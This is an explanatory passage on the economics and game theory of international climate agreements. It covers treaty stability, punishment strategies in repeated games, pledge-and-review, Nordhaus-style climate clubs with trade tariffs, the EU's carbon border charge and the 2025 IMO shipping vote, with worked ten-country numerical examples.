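Without that promise, payments can make a treaty less stable by increasing each donor's gain from leaving. Nordhaus argues in *Climate Clubs* that transfers tend to destabilise climate treaties. Suppose the three original members each pay $50 million so that a fourth earns as much inside as outside. Each donor now earns $1,350 million, more than it had in the treaty of three. But it would earn $1,550 million by leaving, a gain of $200 million, compared with $150 million in a treaty of four without payments. *Modesty pays* (Finus, 2004) makes the related criticism that models with transfers neglect free riding among donors.

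### Asking each member for less

A treaty can also keep its members by requiring smaller cuts. Suppose the ten countries agree that each member will cut 3.5 million tonnes for every country in the treaty, instead of the 10 million that would be best for the members. With all ten in, each cuts 35 million tonnes and earns about $2,888 million. If one leaves, the other nine cut 31.5 million tonnes each, and the country that left earns $2,885 million. That is slightly less than it would earn by staying, so all ten stay.

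This modest treaty cuts 350 million tonnes, more than twice as much as the ambitious treaty of three. The ten countries together earn about $28.9 billion from it, compared with $14.3 billion under the treaty of three and $50 billion at the optimum. Barrett argued in a 2003 book that a broad, shallow treaty can do better than a narrow, deep one, though Chander and Tulkens objected that a model of identical countries is weak support for the claim.

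The modest rule also works only if the members keep to it after all ten have joined. At that point they would all be better off if each cut 100 million tonnes, but if they raised the target to that level, a member would again gain by leaving.

### Costly exits and unfinished treaties

In *Free-riding, Participation, Coalitions*, Harstad found a different reason why many countries might join. In that model, countries choose both their emissions and their investment in clean technology. A country with plenty of clean technology will face demands for deeper cuts in the next round of talks, so countries invest little when a new round is close. When a treaty fixes emissions but not investment, and one country stays out, the others sign only a short agreement while they wait for it to return. Investment then falls, so the outsider loses more by staying out than it would in the standard model. If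 the treaty could also fix investment, this extra loss would disappear and only a few countries would join.

*Does the grand coalition form?* (Heitzig, 2026) models countries that can sign agreements one after another, so that an early bloc can later join a wider treaty, and can make unlimited side payments. Cancelling any agreement also cancels the wider ones built on it, much as in Chander and Tulkens's threat. In this model, a treaty covering every country lasts once it forms, however much or little governments care about the future. Such a treaty always forms among three countries, but whether it must eventually form among four or more is an open question. The gains it divides are measured from the situation in which countries sign it, so a country that expects a better share from another starting point has a reason to hold out.

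Grabisch and colleagues model how a penalty for leaving a treaty, such as damage to a country's reputation, affects who stays in. Their model has four countries, three that suffer from pollution and one that does not, which join or leave one at a time. Without a penalty, the process always ends with a treaty between two of the three that suffer. The full treaty does not last because the country that does not suffer earns 4.5 outside it and about 3.1 inside (in the model's units). A penalty of at least 1.42 cancels the gain from leaving, so nobody leaves the full treaty.

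But the full treaty forms only if the country that does not suffer moves first, which happens in 19% of cases. Otherwise two of the others sign a treaty, and the remaining countries still gain by staying out. Grabisch and colleagues argue that farsighted countries should choose the route to the full treaty, because it leaves none of them worse off if the gains are divided suitably. In their model the exit cost keeps members in, but it gives an outsider no reason to join a treaty that two countries have already signed.

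## Can repeated dealings and the threat of retaliation hold an agreement together?

In most of the models so far, countries choose once, so none can respond if another defects. Real governments meet every year and expect to keep meeting, so a country that breaks its word may lose the others' cooperation later. Game theorists study this with repeated games, in which the same players face the same choice repeatedly and can respond to what the others did.

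### When the threat of collapse is enough

Suppose the ten countries agree that each will cut 100 million tonnes a year, and that if any of them ever cuts less, all will go back to cutting 10 million for good. Game theorists call this unforgiving kind of trigger strategy "grim".

A country that cheats earns $9,050 million a year instead of $5,000 million until the others react, and $950 million a year from then on. It gains 4,050 in the first period and loses 4,050 in every later one. Whether that is worth doing depends on the discount factor δ (delta), the value today of a dollar due one period from now. Cheating doesn't pay if

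δ ≥ (9,050 − 5,000) / (9,050 − 950) = 0.5

If other countries take five years to react, a discount factor of 0.5 corresponds to a discount rate of about 15% a year. Governments usually apply much lower rates to public projects, so impatience is not the obstacle. In *On International Cooperation*, Harstad (2024) finds the same threshold of one half for any number of countries with this kind of cost curve. Less patient countries could still sustain smaller cuts. In the ten-country example, each could credibly promise to cut up to 180δ million tonnes beyond the 10 million it would cut anyway.

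The threat of retaliation can hold an agreement together only if the countries don't know which round will be the last. If they knew, no country would have a reason to comply in that round, since no punishment could follow. The threat of punishment would then fail to deter anyone in the round before, and so on back to the first. Harstad suggests that this is one reason the Paris Agreement has countries renew their pledges every five years without an end date.

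The general result, known as the folk theorem, is that if players are patient enough, repetition can sustain any outcome that leaves each of them better off than the worst the others could force on it. These outcomes include full cooperation, partial cooperation and, as a limiting case, no cooperation. Barrett (1998) complains in *A Theory of International Cooperation* that the one-shot game cannot explain why countries ever cooperate, while the repeated game cannot explain why they ever fail to.

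### Would the others carry out the threat?

Once a country has cheated, the other nine have to decide whether to punish it by ending their own deep cuts. As the last section showed, that would leave each of them with $950 million a year, compared with $4,150 million if they carried on without the deserter and $5,000 million if they forgave it and all ten resumed. No single country would gain by cutting deeply while the rest had stopped, so in that narrow sense the threat is credible. But governments can talk to one another, and all ten would prefer to drop the punishment and resume the cuts. A country thinking of cheating can foresee this, which weakens the threat.

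A threat is renegotiation-proof if the punishers would still want to carry it out after a country cheats. Barrett applied this test to environmental treaties in 1994, and the 1998 paper uses it to find how many countries can sustain full cooperation. It replaces the grim strategy with a milder one called Getting-Even. A country that cheats in one period must make its full cut in the next, while the others cut only as much as suits them. Then all countries resume full cooperation.

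The punishers now benefit from the punishment, because they enjoy the deserter's cut without cutting their own emissions. But in a treaty of all ten countries, they would still do better to forgive the deserter at once. Each would then earn $5,000 million a year, compared with $1,850 million while the deserter made amends. For a treaty of k countries, punishing is at least as good as forgiving only if k² − 4k + 3 ≤ 0. This is the same condition as for a stable coalition in the one-shot game, and it allows at most three members.

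In Barrett's own model, each country chooses between a full cut and none. Getting-Even produces the same treaty sizes there as the one-shot game did, four countries if avoiding a tonne costs $35 and nine if it costs $85. Barrett gives a case in which 150 countries can sustain full cooperation, but each pays 149 to receive 150. Barrett's paradox applies here too, because punishers harm themselves more as the gains from cooperating grow.

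### Is cheating or staying out the bigger problem?

Two legal scholars, Abram and Antonia Chayes, argued in the 1990s that states mostly keep their treaties out of respect for international law, and that sanctions matter little. The political scientists Downs, Rocke and Barsoom replied that states comply because their treaties require so little of them.

Barrett tried to settle this by supposing that the Chayeses were right and every country always keeps its word. The same number of countries would sign as in the repeated game, provided that a country's cost of cutting emissions doesn't depend on how many others cut. The worst a country can do by cheating is behave as if it had left, so a threat strong enough to stop countries leaving also stops them cheating. Barrett concludes that cooperation is limited by the need to deter free riders, and that deterring them is also enough to enforce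 compliance.

Harstad thinks compliance is arguably harder to secure than participation. If a country openly refuses to join, the others adjust their cuts straight away, but if it joins and cheats, they keep cutting until they notice. In the ten-country example, leaving openly earns a country $8,150 million a year, while cheating secretly earns it $9,050 million. Barrett assumes discount rates are close to zero, in which case a few years of extra profit hardly matter. The disagreement is therefore partly about how long cheating goes unanswered.

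### Delay and detection

The table shows how the grim threat weakens when the other countries are slow to retaliate, may miss a breach, or forgive it. The last column gives the highest yearly discount rate at which a country in the ten-country example would still comply.

| Others respond after | Chance that they detect cheating | Cooperation stops for | Highest discount rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 100% | ever | 15% |
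| 10 years | 100% | ever | 7.2% |
| 5 years | 50% | ever | 8.4% |
| 10 years | 50% | ever | 4.1% |
| 5 years | 100% | 10 years | 10% |
| 5 years | 100% | 5 years | none |

In the last row, the deserter loses in the second five years exactly what it gained in the first, so any discounting makes cheating worthwhile. A ten-year lag is plausible when a treaty sets targets for five-year periods and governments judge the results only after the period ends. With a ten-year lag and even odds of detection, whether retaliation deters cheating does depend on how patient the parties are.

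Better monitoring therefore allows deeper cuts, as Harstad points out. But according to Battaglini and Harstad's *The Political Economy of Weak Treaties* (2016), most environmental treaties have no effective monitoring or enforcement. Outsiders can estimate national emissions from fossil fuels reasonably well, so delay may matter more than secrecy for climate treaties.

A threat that every country will abandon the agreement requires little information, because nobody has to establish who cheated. Dutta and Radner, whose work Harstad reviews, model countries that watch only the total amount of greenhouse gas in the air and abandon restraint if it passes a threshold. But an honest mistake would end the treaty too.

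### Punishing the deserter and nobody else

One way round Barrett's result is to have only some of the members punish. Heitzig, Lessmann and Zou (2011), in *Self-enforcing strategies to deter free-riding in the climate change mitigation game*, credit this idea to Froyn and Hovi. Suppose one of the ten cheats and then returns. For one period, five of the others cut only 10 million tonnes each, while the remaining four and the deserter cut 100 million each. The five each earn $5,450 million a year, more than the $5,000 million they would get by forgiving, so they refuse to renegotiate. The deserter earns $500 million, so it loses $4,500 million after gaining $4,050 million by cheating. That deters cheating if the discount factor is at least 0.9, which with five-year periods means a discount rate of at most about 2% a year.

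But the four bystanders also drop to $500 million. Barrett considered having only some members punish a deserter, but rejected the idea because the countries that keep cutting would rather forgive. Here, those countries and the deserter could easily pay the five to call off the punishment.

Heitzig and colleagues close that gap by keeping the total cut the same during the punishment and changing only who pays for it. (*Cooperation on Climate-Change Mitigation*, a simulation study that circulated as a draft in 2010, had used the same idea with harsher penalties.) Each country's obligation for the next period is

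target + factor × (its own shortfall − the average shortfall)

Suppose one of the ten delivers 10 million tonnes instead of 100 million. Its shortfall is 90 million tonnes, and the average shortfall across the ten is 9 million. With a discount factor of 0.5, the penalty factor has to be at least 2. At a factor of 2, the deserter then owes 100 + 2 × (90 − 9) = 262 million tonnes, and each of the others owes 100 − 2 × 9 = 82 million. The total is still 1,000 million.

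If countries can trade their obligations, each still makes the cheapest 100 million tonnes of cuts at home. The deserter buys the other 162 million at $100 a tonne, which costs it $16,200 million a year, at least twice what it gained by falling short. The other nine each receive $1,800 million from the sale, so they have no reason to forgive the deserter. No change could benefit all ten, because their total payoff is already at its maximum. Small errors lead to small corrections, and full cooperation resumes one period after the deserter pays.

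The Kyoto Protocol's rule was similar but lacked the offset. A country that missed its target had to make up 1.3 times the shortfall in the next period, on top of its new target. Heitzig and colleagues object that this pushes total cuts above the efficient level, which gives every country a reason to relax the rule, and that a country that never makes up its shortfall goes unpunished.

Their own result depends on the market in obligations, which lets the burden shift at no cost to the group as a whole. They also assume that everyone learns each country's contribution after every period, and that obligations can grow without limit. If the deserter kept cutting only 10 million tonnes, it would owe 262 million in the second period, 554 million in the third and 1,079 million in the fourth. By then the other nine would be supposed to emit more than they would with no climate policy. Heitzig and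 colleagues reply that rational countries would never get that far, since everyone expects the deserter to comply next time. That expectation is hard to sustain after three refusals, and a deserter facing a bill of $16 billion a year could also leave the agreement.

### How long should a treaty last?

The analysis so far has taken the length of a period as given, but treaty members can choose it. In *Participation and Duration of Environmental Agreements* (Battaglini and Harstad 2016), which gives the model behind Harstad's result in the last section, members use that choice as a threat against a country that stays out. Countries invest little in clean technology when a new round of talks is near, which economists call a hold-up problem. If the others sign only a short treaty while they wait for the outsider to join, the low investment hurts the outsider too.

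If all the expected members joined, they would sign a long treaty. If some stayed out, the rest could carry out a threat to sign a short one. This can be in their interest, unlike carrying out a threat to stop cutting emissions, because they would rather wait one period than lock in a smaller group.

How many countries this can hold depends on x, the cost of replacing fossil fuel with clean energy relative to the cost of using less energy. The largest possible treaty is the smaller of two limits in Harstad's lecture notes. Members must prefer to wait for a missing country, which sets a limit of 1 + 1/(1 − √((x + δ)/(x + 1))). And each country must prefer joining to staying out for one period. This sets a limit of 3 + 2δ/(x − δ) if x is greater than δ, and no limit otherwise. With a discount factor of 0.8, the results are:

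| Relative cost of clean energy, x | Largest treaty |
|---|---|
| 0.3 | 13 countries |
| 0.9 | 19 countries |
| 1.5 | 5 countries |
| 3 | 3 countries |

If clean energy is very cheap, a period of low investment hurts the members too much for them to wait for the outsider to join. If it is expensive, low investment hardly hurts the outsider. Treaties of two or three countries are possible in every case, so countries would also have to coordinate on the large one.

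The model's result depends on the treaty leaving out investment and on members being free to set its length after they see who has joined. If the length is fixed in advance, the limit returns to three members. Eichner and Kollenbach found that the same happens when a change in the order of moves removes the hold-up problem. The model also assumes that members obey their emissions limits while the treaty runs, so it addresses free riding by outsiders but not cheating by members.

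Even without free riders, the best length for a treaty is a compromise. In Harstad's handbook chapter, a series of short treaties can leave every country worse off than no treaty, because the investment lost before each round of talks outweighs the emissions saved. But nobody knows what limits will make sense in fifty years, and the greater the uncertainty, the shorter the best treaty. One remedy is to agree on very tight limits at first and loosen them later by consent, though to an observer this would look like a series of broken promises. Countries then invest so that they can meet the tight limits more easily, which improves their bargaining position when talks reopen.

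A country with plenty of clean technology gains less from cheating, so a treaty might sensibly require more investment in it than efficiency alone would justify. But Harstad finds that where clean technology is cheap, countries that have invested heavily in it have little use for fossil fuel, so they cannot credibly threaten to burn more if another country cheats.

### Letting each country write its own pledge

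Under pledge-and-review, the Paris procedure, each country proposes its own cut, and the parties make new pledges every few years. Harstad (2020), in *Pledge-and-Review Bargaining*, argues that countries pledge somewhat more than they would have cut anyway, because they are unsure how long the others would tolerate delay and a low pledge might lead someone to reject the whole package. In the model, each country therefore gives the others' payoffs a weight w between 0 and 1. Kyoto-style bargaining over everyone's targets at once corresponds to a weight of 1.

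Like the modest treaty described earlier, a treaty with lower weights requires less of its members and so keeps more of them, up to 1 + 2/w countries. If w were 2/9, all ten would join and each would cut 30 million tonnes, the same as each member of the treaty of three. The world total would be 300 million tonnes instead of 160 million.

The two numbers match because, in the largest agreement that holds, the weights a member places on all the others always add up to 2. Each member therefore acts as if it counted the damage to three countries, including itself. If 195 identical countries took part, each would count about 1.5% of the world's damage, so participation would be broad but emission cuts would fall far short of the efficient level.

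Modest pledges are also easier to keep. With w at 2/9, the threat of collapse deters cheating if the discount factor is at least 1/9, compared with 1/2 for full cuts. But this calculation again assumes the grim threat, and Harstad concedes that fewer treaties would hold if countries could renegotiate the punishment. In the ten-country example they would want to renegotiate, because collapse would cost each of them $1,600 million a year.

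The advantage over Kyoto-style bargaining also depends on having many countries left to attract. If every country would have joined anyway, lower weights only make the cuts smaller. Eichner and Schopf (2021), in *Pledge and Review Bargaining in Environmental Agreements*, compared the two procedures in Battaglini and Harstad's model and found many cases in which every country does better under the Kyoto procedure, even though fewer sign.

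### Can a small treaty grow?

A treaty might also start small and gain members. *A Dynamic Analysis of International Environmental Agreements under Partial Cooperation* (Colombo, Labrecciosa and Long, 2022) models countries that can join or leave at any moment and give each other's welfare less weight than their own. In the model, membership rises over time if the game has a known end date, but stays constant if it has no end date.

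The reason seems to be that, with an end in sight, each tonne avoided has fewer years left to bring benefits. In the full-cut-or-none example, with a cost of $35 a tonne, four countries are enough to justify cutting when a tonne is worth $10 to each of them, but it takes six when it is worth $6 and nine when it is worth $4. At $3, even all ten are too few, and the treaty ends. Membership growth of this kind is a sign that the treaty is losing value. In an earlier model where pollution builds up, by contrast, Rubio and Ulph found that membership shrinks.

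In other models, large treaties are possible because countries can negotiate again. In Kováč and Schmidt's model, as summarised by Colombo and colleagues, countries that fail to agree can try again after a delay. A small group may then refuse to settle for a small treaty, so a reluctant country must choose between joining and waiting. Karp and Sakamoto let members decide each period whether to keep their treaty or dissolve it. Small treaties dissolve and large ones last, as long as countries are patient and only moderately optimistic about what would replace the current treaty. If they were sure of a better deal, they would give up a workable treaty, and if they expected nothing better, they would keep a small one.

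## Can trade penalties make joining worthwhile?

When treaty members punish a deserter by ending their own cuts, they also harm themselves. Nordhaus calls this an internal penalty because the punishers can only change their choices within the same game. An external penalty changes the payoffs by involving something countries value for other reasons. For example, members of a treaty to protect whales could tax imports from a country that continues whaling.

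Trade is the obvious choice for a penalty because nearly every country gains from it, and members can tax one country's goods without taxing anyone else's. Members keep cutting emissions while the tariff is in force, and the tariff brings them revenue. The ozone treaty of 1987 penalized non-members with trade bans.

### A club with a fixed price

In Nordhaus's climate club, members agree on a minimum carbon price, which each can meet with a tax, a permit market or both. They trade with one another without penalties and put the same percentage tariff on all imports from non-members. Poor countries are exempt until they reach middle income. The price and the tariff are set before countries decide whether to join, whereas in the standard treaty model members set their cuts after they see who has joined.

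Suppose the ten countries can join a club with a carbon price of $100. A member cuts 100 million tonnes a year and an outsider cuts 10 million, so joining costs a country a net $4,050 million no matter how many others join. Suppose also that each member's tariff costs each outsider $600 million a year. The table gives amounts in millions of dollars a year.

| Other countries already in the club | Cost of joining | Penalty avoided by joining | Net gain from joining |
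|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4,050 | 0 | −4,050 |
| 3 | 4,050 | 1,800 | −2,250 |
| 6 | 4,050 | 3,600 | −450 |
| **7** | **4,050** | **4,200** | **150** |
| 9 | 4,050 | 5,400 | 1,350 |

A country earns more by joining than by staying out once seven others belong. A club of eight therefore attracts the last two countries, while a club of six loses its members. The game has two Nash equilibria, one in which nobody joins and one in which all ten do, so the penalty has turned a prisoner's dilemma into a coordination game. In the second equilibrium, every country earns $5,000 million and nobody pays a tariff.

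Joining a club with a price of p dollars costs a country (p − 10)²/2 million dollars before any penalty. At $50 that is only $800 million, and two other members are enough to make joining worthwhile. A $50 club would give each country $3,750 million a year, three quarters of what the $100 club would.

### Who would go first?

In the example, the first few members lose a lot, but tariff revenue could reduce their loss. When a large economy taxes imports, foreign sellers usually lower their prices somewhat to keep their customers, so they bear part of the tax. A small tariff can therefore leave the importing country better off overall.

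If each member gains $300 million a year from its tariff on each outsider, joining pays once five others belong instead of seven. If it gains $500 million, even the first country comes out ahead. It collects $4,500 million from the other nine and pays $4,050 million for its extra cuts. Joining is then a dominant strategy, and the equilibrium in which nobody joins disappears. (A member gains less than the $600 million that the outsider loses, because tariffs also waste some of the benefits of trade.)

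But a country that gains from taxing its neighbours' goods would gain from doing so even without pricing carbon. It refrains mainly because trade agreements forbid such tariffs and its neighbours would respond with their own. The club therefore has to give only its members the right to use these tariffs, and outsiders have to refrain from retaliating. Nordhaus assumes both, and proposes "climate amendments" to trade law that would allow the tariffs and prohibit retaliation.

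### Nordhaus's fifteen regions

To see what tariff would be needed in practice, Nordhaus built a model of 15 regions with data on output, emissions and trade, centred on 2011. Each region joins if that raises its own income, after counting climate damage, abatement costs and tariffs. A program starts with some group of members, picks regions at random, and lets them join or leave if every region picked would gain. It stops when it can find no set of regions that would all gain by switching.

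In one example, all other rich countries belong to the club, the club price is $25 a tonne and the tariff is 4%. Without the tariff, the United States would be $8.2 billion a year better off outside. With it, staying out costs the country $15.6 billion in lost trade income, while joining brings in $36.7 billion from tariffs on the remaining outsiders. The net gain from joining is $44.1 billion. The $15.6 billion penalty alone would outweigh the $8.2 billion advantage of staying out.

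Nordhaus tested tariffs from 0% to 10% at four club prices, each time assuming the price equalled the global social cost of carbon. No region joined without a tariff.

| Club price per tonne | Emissions cut if all join | What the tariff achieves |
|---|---|---|
| $12.50 | 9% | All or most regions join at very low rates |
| $25 | 18% | Nine regions join at 1%, and a rate of 2% to 3% secures full participation and all the gains |
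| $50 | 36% | Tariffs of 5% or more secure over 90% of the possible gains |
| $100 | 72% | Even 10% does not bring everyone in |

Participation falls at high prices because the cost of joining rises much faster than the price. A country that bears a tenth of the world's damage would price carbon at $2.50 on its own if the global cost were $25, and at $10 if it were $100. To join a club that charges the full global cost, it would have to raise its price by $22.50 or $90, respectively. With Nordhaus's cost curve, a gap four times as wide costs 16 times as much to close, while the loss from the tariff stays the same. The penalty also weakens as regions drop out, because fewer members levy the tariff. At most tariff rates, a club that requires $100 ends up with a lower average world carbon price than one that requires $50.

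A 2% tariff is also roughly proportionate to the harm a country causes by staying out. If the United States alone stayed out of the $25 club, its extra emissions would do $16 billion of damage a year to other countries, and the tariff would cost it $10 billion. Across all regions, the damage adds up to $124 billion and the penalties to $102 billion.

Regions with dirty industry and little trade are the least likely to join. South Africa joined in 45% of the cases with a tariff and India in 53%, compared with 83% for the EU. Regions would also disagree about the carbon price. With a global cost of $25 and a 5% tariff, China would prefer $14, the United States $28 and the EU $38. Even South Africa, the least enthusiastic, prefers a club price of up to $18 to no agreement.

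These results depend heavily on the abatement costs Nordhaus assumed, especially at $50 and $100. They also cover a single period, but an efficient carbon price rises over time and would eventually reach the range where the tariff fails. In *Dynamic climate clubs*, Nordhaus (2021) modeled a club over many years and concluded that tariff penalties and rapid progress in clean technology can together reach governments' climate goals. Cheaper technology lowers the cost of joining, which a tariff can't do.

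### Taxing the carbon in imports

Most governments that have considered a trade measure prefer a carbon border adjustment, a charge on imports in proportion to the emissions from producing them. Its usual purpose is to protect domestic producers and reduce leakage. It gives other governments only a weak reason to act, because most of a country's emissions don't come from making exports. Nordhaus gives the example of American coal power, which is a large source of emissions even though the country exports less than 1% of its electricity.

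Farrokhi and Lashkaripour (2025), in *Can Trade Policy Mitigate Climate Change?*, estimated the most that either approach could achieve. Their model covers 18 industries in 19 countries and regions and uses a global social cost of carbon of $156 a tonne. If each government sets the carbon tax that best suits its own country, world emissions fall by 5.4%. If each also sets the border taxes that suit it best, emissions fall by 6.6%. The efficient policy, a $156 carbon tax everywhere, would cut emissions by 41%.

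Border taxes therefore lower the emissions that remain after the domestic taxes by another 1.3%, when the efficient policy would lower them by another 37.6%. Dividing the first figure by the second gives 3.4%, the share of the shortfall that border taxes make up. Three things limit them:

- The tax depends on the average emissions of a foreign industry, so a single firm that cleans up pays the same as before.
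- Industries that trade little produce more than 80% of the emissions from production. Transport alone accounts for 27%.
- Border taxes make fossil fuel cheaper, so some emissions leak to countries with little climate policy.

The border taxes also lower the world's real consumption by about 0.5%, almost as much as the efficient carbon tax does.

The same border taxes achieve much more when used as a threat. In Farrokhi and Lashkaripour's club, a few core members commit first, and the other countries then decide whether to join. Members trade freely with one another and charge outsiders the border taxes that benefit members most, typically around 17%. Outsiders may retaliate with their own tariffs. The table gives the highest carbon price at which every country still joins.

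| Core members | Highest price that all accept | Cut in world emissions | Share of the efficient cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU | – | about 14% | 33% |
| EU and United States | $53 | 18.6% | 45% |
| EU, United States and China | $89 | 28% | 68% |

The club's 68% counts its whole cut, while the border taxes' 3.4% counts only what they add to domestic carbon taxes. Domestic carbon taxes and border taxes together would deliver 16% of the efficient cut. The club would still achieve far more, mainly because it makes governments tax all the carbon their countries burn, including carbon from services such as haircuts and bus rides.

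The club's success depends on its core members going ahead even if others hesitate. Farrokhi and Lashkaripour assume they will, and do not ask whether the United States or China would want to be a core member.

### A tariff of 50 per cent

Bourany (2025), in *The Optimal Design of Climate Agreements*, asked which club would be best for the world if every country, or group of countries, were free to leave. That club would have a carbon tax of $110 a tonne and a 50% tariff on goods from non-members, and it would include every country except Russia and other former Soviet states, Saudi Arabia, Nigeria and Iran. If free riding were not a problem, the best tax would be $130.

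The tax is lower than that because several countries in the Middle East, South Asia and Africa would refuse to join at $130, whatever the tariff. A tariff can take away no more than a country's gains from trade, and for some countries those gains are smaller than the cost of a high carbon tax. The oil exporters outside the club would accept only a very small tax, and the world is better off leaving them out than lowering the tax for everybody. A tariff on their oil and gas would bring them in, because it would reduce the income they most depend on.

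Bourany also replaced the 50% tariff with a charge on the carbon in imports. The charge would have to be $1,250 a tonne to deter free riding as strongly as the tariff. Producing a dollar's worth of traded goods emits only about 0.3 kilograms of CO2, so a border charge of $110 a tonne would add about 3 cents to their price. If trade rules required the border charge to match the carbon price at home, the club would lose most of its power to deter free riding.

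In this model, retaliation can help or hurt a climate club. When outsiders answer with tariffs of their own, members have more reason to leave a club that combines a high carbon tax with a moderate tariff. But if the club is large enough to threaten a trade war that outsiders would lose badly, every country joins, even with a very high carbon tax.

### Two tiers

A small group could also ask less of everyone else. *Tiered Climate Clubs* (Iverson, 2024) proposes that a first tier of rich economies set its own carbon price, and that all other countries face tariffs unless they charge at least a fixed fraction of that price, called the match rate.

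In the ten-country example, matching would lead the first tier to set a higher price. Suppose two countries form the first tier and the match rate is one half. When the pair raise their price by a dollar, each cuts a million more tonnes and each of the other eight cuts half a million more, so the world cuts six million more tonnes instead of two million. Because each tonne does the pair $20 of damage, they would set a price of $20 without matching. With matching they set $60, and the other eight charge $30. The world then cuts 360 million tonnes, compared with 120 million under an ordinary treaty of two. For each of the eight, going from $10 to $30 costs a net $200 million a year, much less than the $1,200 million it would lose if both first-tier members taxed its goods.

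In Iverson's model of eleven large economies and the rest of the world, the most plausible first tier is the EU and the United States. They would price carbon at 60% of its global social cost and require everyone else to charge about 42% of that. With the social cost at $120 a tonne, the two prices would be roughly $72 and $30. World emission cuts would reach about a third of the efficient level, compared with 7% if every country acted alone and 9% under an ordinary club of just those two. (Earlier versions of the paper gave higher figures. Iverson lowered them after finding that the use of GDP at market exchange rates had made poorer countries look too carbon-intensive.)

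The tariffs needed are modest. Less than 1% would be enough for Britain and Canada, which depend heavily on the two markets, and about 5% for Australia and Brazil. The United States would need the largest threat, a tariff of more than 7% from the EU, to keep it at the agreed price. Without threats between the two founders, the club would reach only 16% of the efficient cut. China would gain almost $70 billion a year in the second tier but lose $10 billion in the first.

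Iverson anticipates the charge of "neocolonial bullying" and replies that second-tier countries gain the most, because they benefit from less warming while their carbon prices stay the lowest in the world. But the model leaves out fairness, and a government may object to having to follow a carbon price set in Brussels and Washington even if its country gains.

### The EU's border charge

No government has set up a club with a general tariff on outsiders. The closest measure in force is the EU's Carbon Border Adjustment Mechanism (CBAM). Importers had to report the emissions in their goods from October 2023, and since January 2026 they have owed a charge on iron and steel, aluminium, cement, fertiliser, hydrogen and electricity. The charge follows the permit price in the EU's carbon market. It starts low and rises as the EU phases out industry's free permits. Importers start paying for 2026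 goods in 2027.

The EU deducts any carbon price already paid in the country of origin from its carbon charge on imports. If a Turkish steel mill owes $80 a tonne at the European border, Turkey can charge the same $80 at home and keep the revenue. *How to navigate the EU's CBAM trilemma*, a 2026 review, reports that the EU charge is mainly meant to equalise carbon costs at the border, but that the European Commission has also repeatedly described it as a way to prompt other countries to adopt equally strict policies. The review calls this second aim the goal of a "*de facto* climate club".

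Some of the EU's trading partners have moved toward carbon markets. Turkey, which sells about two fifths of its exports to the EU, passed a climate law in July 2025 that provides for one. Brazil legislated for a carbon market in December 2024, India is building one, and China extended its national market to steel, cement and aluminium in 2025. Turkey's law is the clearest response to Europe. China had planned to add these industries years earlier, and most of its steel never goes to the EU. The timing of these changes is consistent with European influence but doesn't show how large that influence was. None of these governments has yet brought its carbon price close to Europe's.

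A country can also qualify for the deduction without a full climate policy, by taxing only the goods it sends to Europe. An exporter can ship steel from its cleanest mill to Rotterdam and sell the rest elsewhere. Farrokhi and Lashkaripour note that the EU scheme is better designed than the border taxes in their model in one respect, because it measures each producer's own emissions where possible, so a foreign firm that cuts its emissions pays less.

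### Protectionism and trade law

Many developing countries regard the charge as protectionism. It makes poor exporters pay more at the border and shields European steelmakers, even though rich countries emitted much of the CO2 now in the air. *The carbon border adjustment mechanism is inefficient in addressing carbon leakage*, a modelling study, also argues that the charge causes unfair welfare losses. Its cooperative alternative is price floors of $90 a tonne in rich countries and $60 or $30 in poorer ones, similar to Iverson's tiers. The 2026 review describes two remedies from the literature. The EU could charge vulnerable countries less, or charge them in full and give them money and technology to adapt, perhaps out of the revenue.

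The complaint persisted at the UN climate conference in Antalya in November 2026, where countries failed to agree on the main political text because of a dispute over fossil fuels. In *'Antalya pact' at COP 31 collapses as EU brinkmanship derails decision*, written for the advocacy group Third World Network, Chatterjee and Kung (2026) report that many developing countries would have accepted the text even though they thought it weak on unilateral trade measures such as the EU's charge. Separate talks on how climate policies affect other economies also ended without agreement.

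Russia challenged the charge at the World Trade Organization (WTO) in May 2025. WTO rules forbid members to discriminate between trading partners or to tax imports more heavily than domestic goods, but allow exceptions for measures that conserve natural resources. In 2001, in a dispute over American limits on shrimp imports, WTO judges accepted that a country may restrict imports because of how foreigners produce them, if it applies the rule flexibly and even-handedly. A border charge that matches a domestic carbon price has a reasonable chance of passing that test. The free permits weaken the EU's case while they last, because a European mill that receives them does not bear the cost the charge is meant to match.

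A flat tariff on everything an outsider sells is much harder to defend, because it breaks both the promise of equal treatment and the tariff ceilings that WTO members have agreed. Nordhaus therefore wants to amend the law, since relying on existing exceptions would leave the club's legitimacy in doubt. *A WTO-Compatible Climate Club that Solves our Climate Problem* (2026) argues that a club can comply under current law. Its members would commit to net zero CO2 emissions and apply a uniform tariff, and only rich countries would have to subsidise breakthrough technologies. Separate clubs without the tariff would cover methane and nitrous oxide.

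Trade law may matter less than it did in 2015. The WTO's appeals body has been unable to hear cases since 2019, because the United States blocked the appointment of judges, so a country that loses a case can stall it by appealing. In 2025 the United States put tariffs of 10% or more on most of its trading partners for reasons unrelated to the climate. These tariffs make a climate penalty easier to imagine, but they undermine the assumption in Nordhaus's model that nobody retaliates. Nordhaus also warned that the open trading system, built over decades of negotiation, should be put at risk only for clear climate benefits.

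The EU has given way to pressure before. In 2012 it extended its carbon market to intercontinental flights. China held up orders for Airbus aircraft, and the US Congress passed a law allowing the government to bar American airlines from taking part. The EU suspended the rule for those flights within the year. In August 2025, under threat of higher American tariffs, it promised the United States more flexibility in applying the border charge.

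### Penalties against joining

Trade penalties can also break up cooperation, as the shipping dispute shows. International shipping produces about 3% of the world's CO2. A ship can register under almost any flag, but port inspectors can enforce the rules of the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN's shipping agency, on any visiting ship. So a carbon charge on ships would be hard to escape once enough ports applied it.

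In April 2025 the IMO approved such a charge in a draft called the Net-Zero Framework, by 63 votes to 16 with 24 abstentions. Large ships would have to reduce the emissions from each unit of energy they use, and those that missed the target would pay $100 or $380 for each excess tonne of emissions, depending on how far they missed it. The money would go into a fund to reward clean ships and help poorer countries.

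The framework still needed formal adoption in October, by two thirds of the parties voting. A week before the session ended, the US government threatened supporting countries with port fees, bans on their ships, visa restrictions for crews, and sanctions on officials. On 17 October, on a motion from Saudi Arabia, the delegates voted 57 to 49 to postpone the decision for a year. In April, supporters of the charge had outnumbered opponents four to one. The American threats are the most obvious change between the two votes, though the votes were on different questions and the oil exporters had opposed the framework from the start.

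In the ten-country example, even a small threat of this kind could break up the club. Suppose nine countries form the $100 club and the tenth stays out. Each member would lose $4,800 million in penalties by leaving and save $4,050 million, so it is better off inside by $750 million. If the tenth country can credibly threaten each member with a loss of more than $750 million, the members leave.

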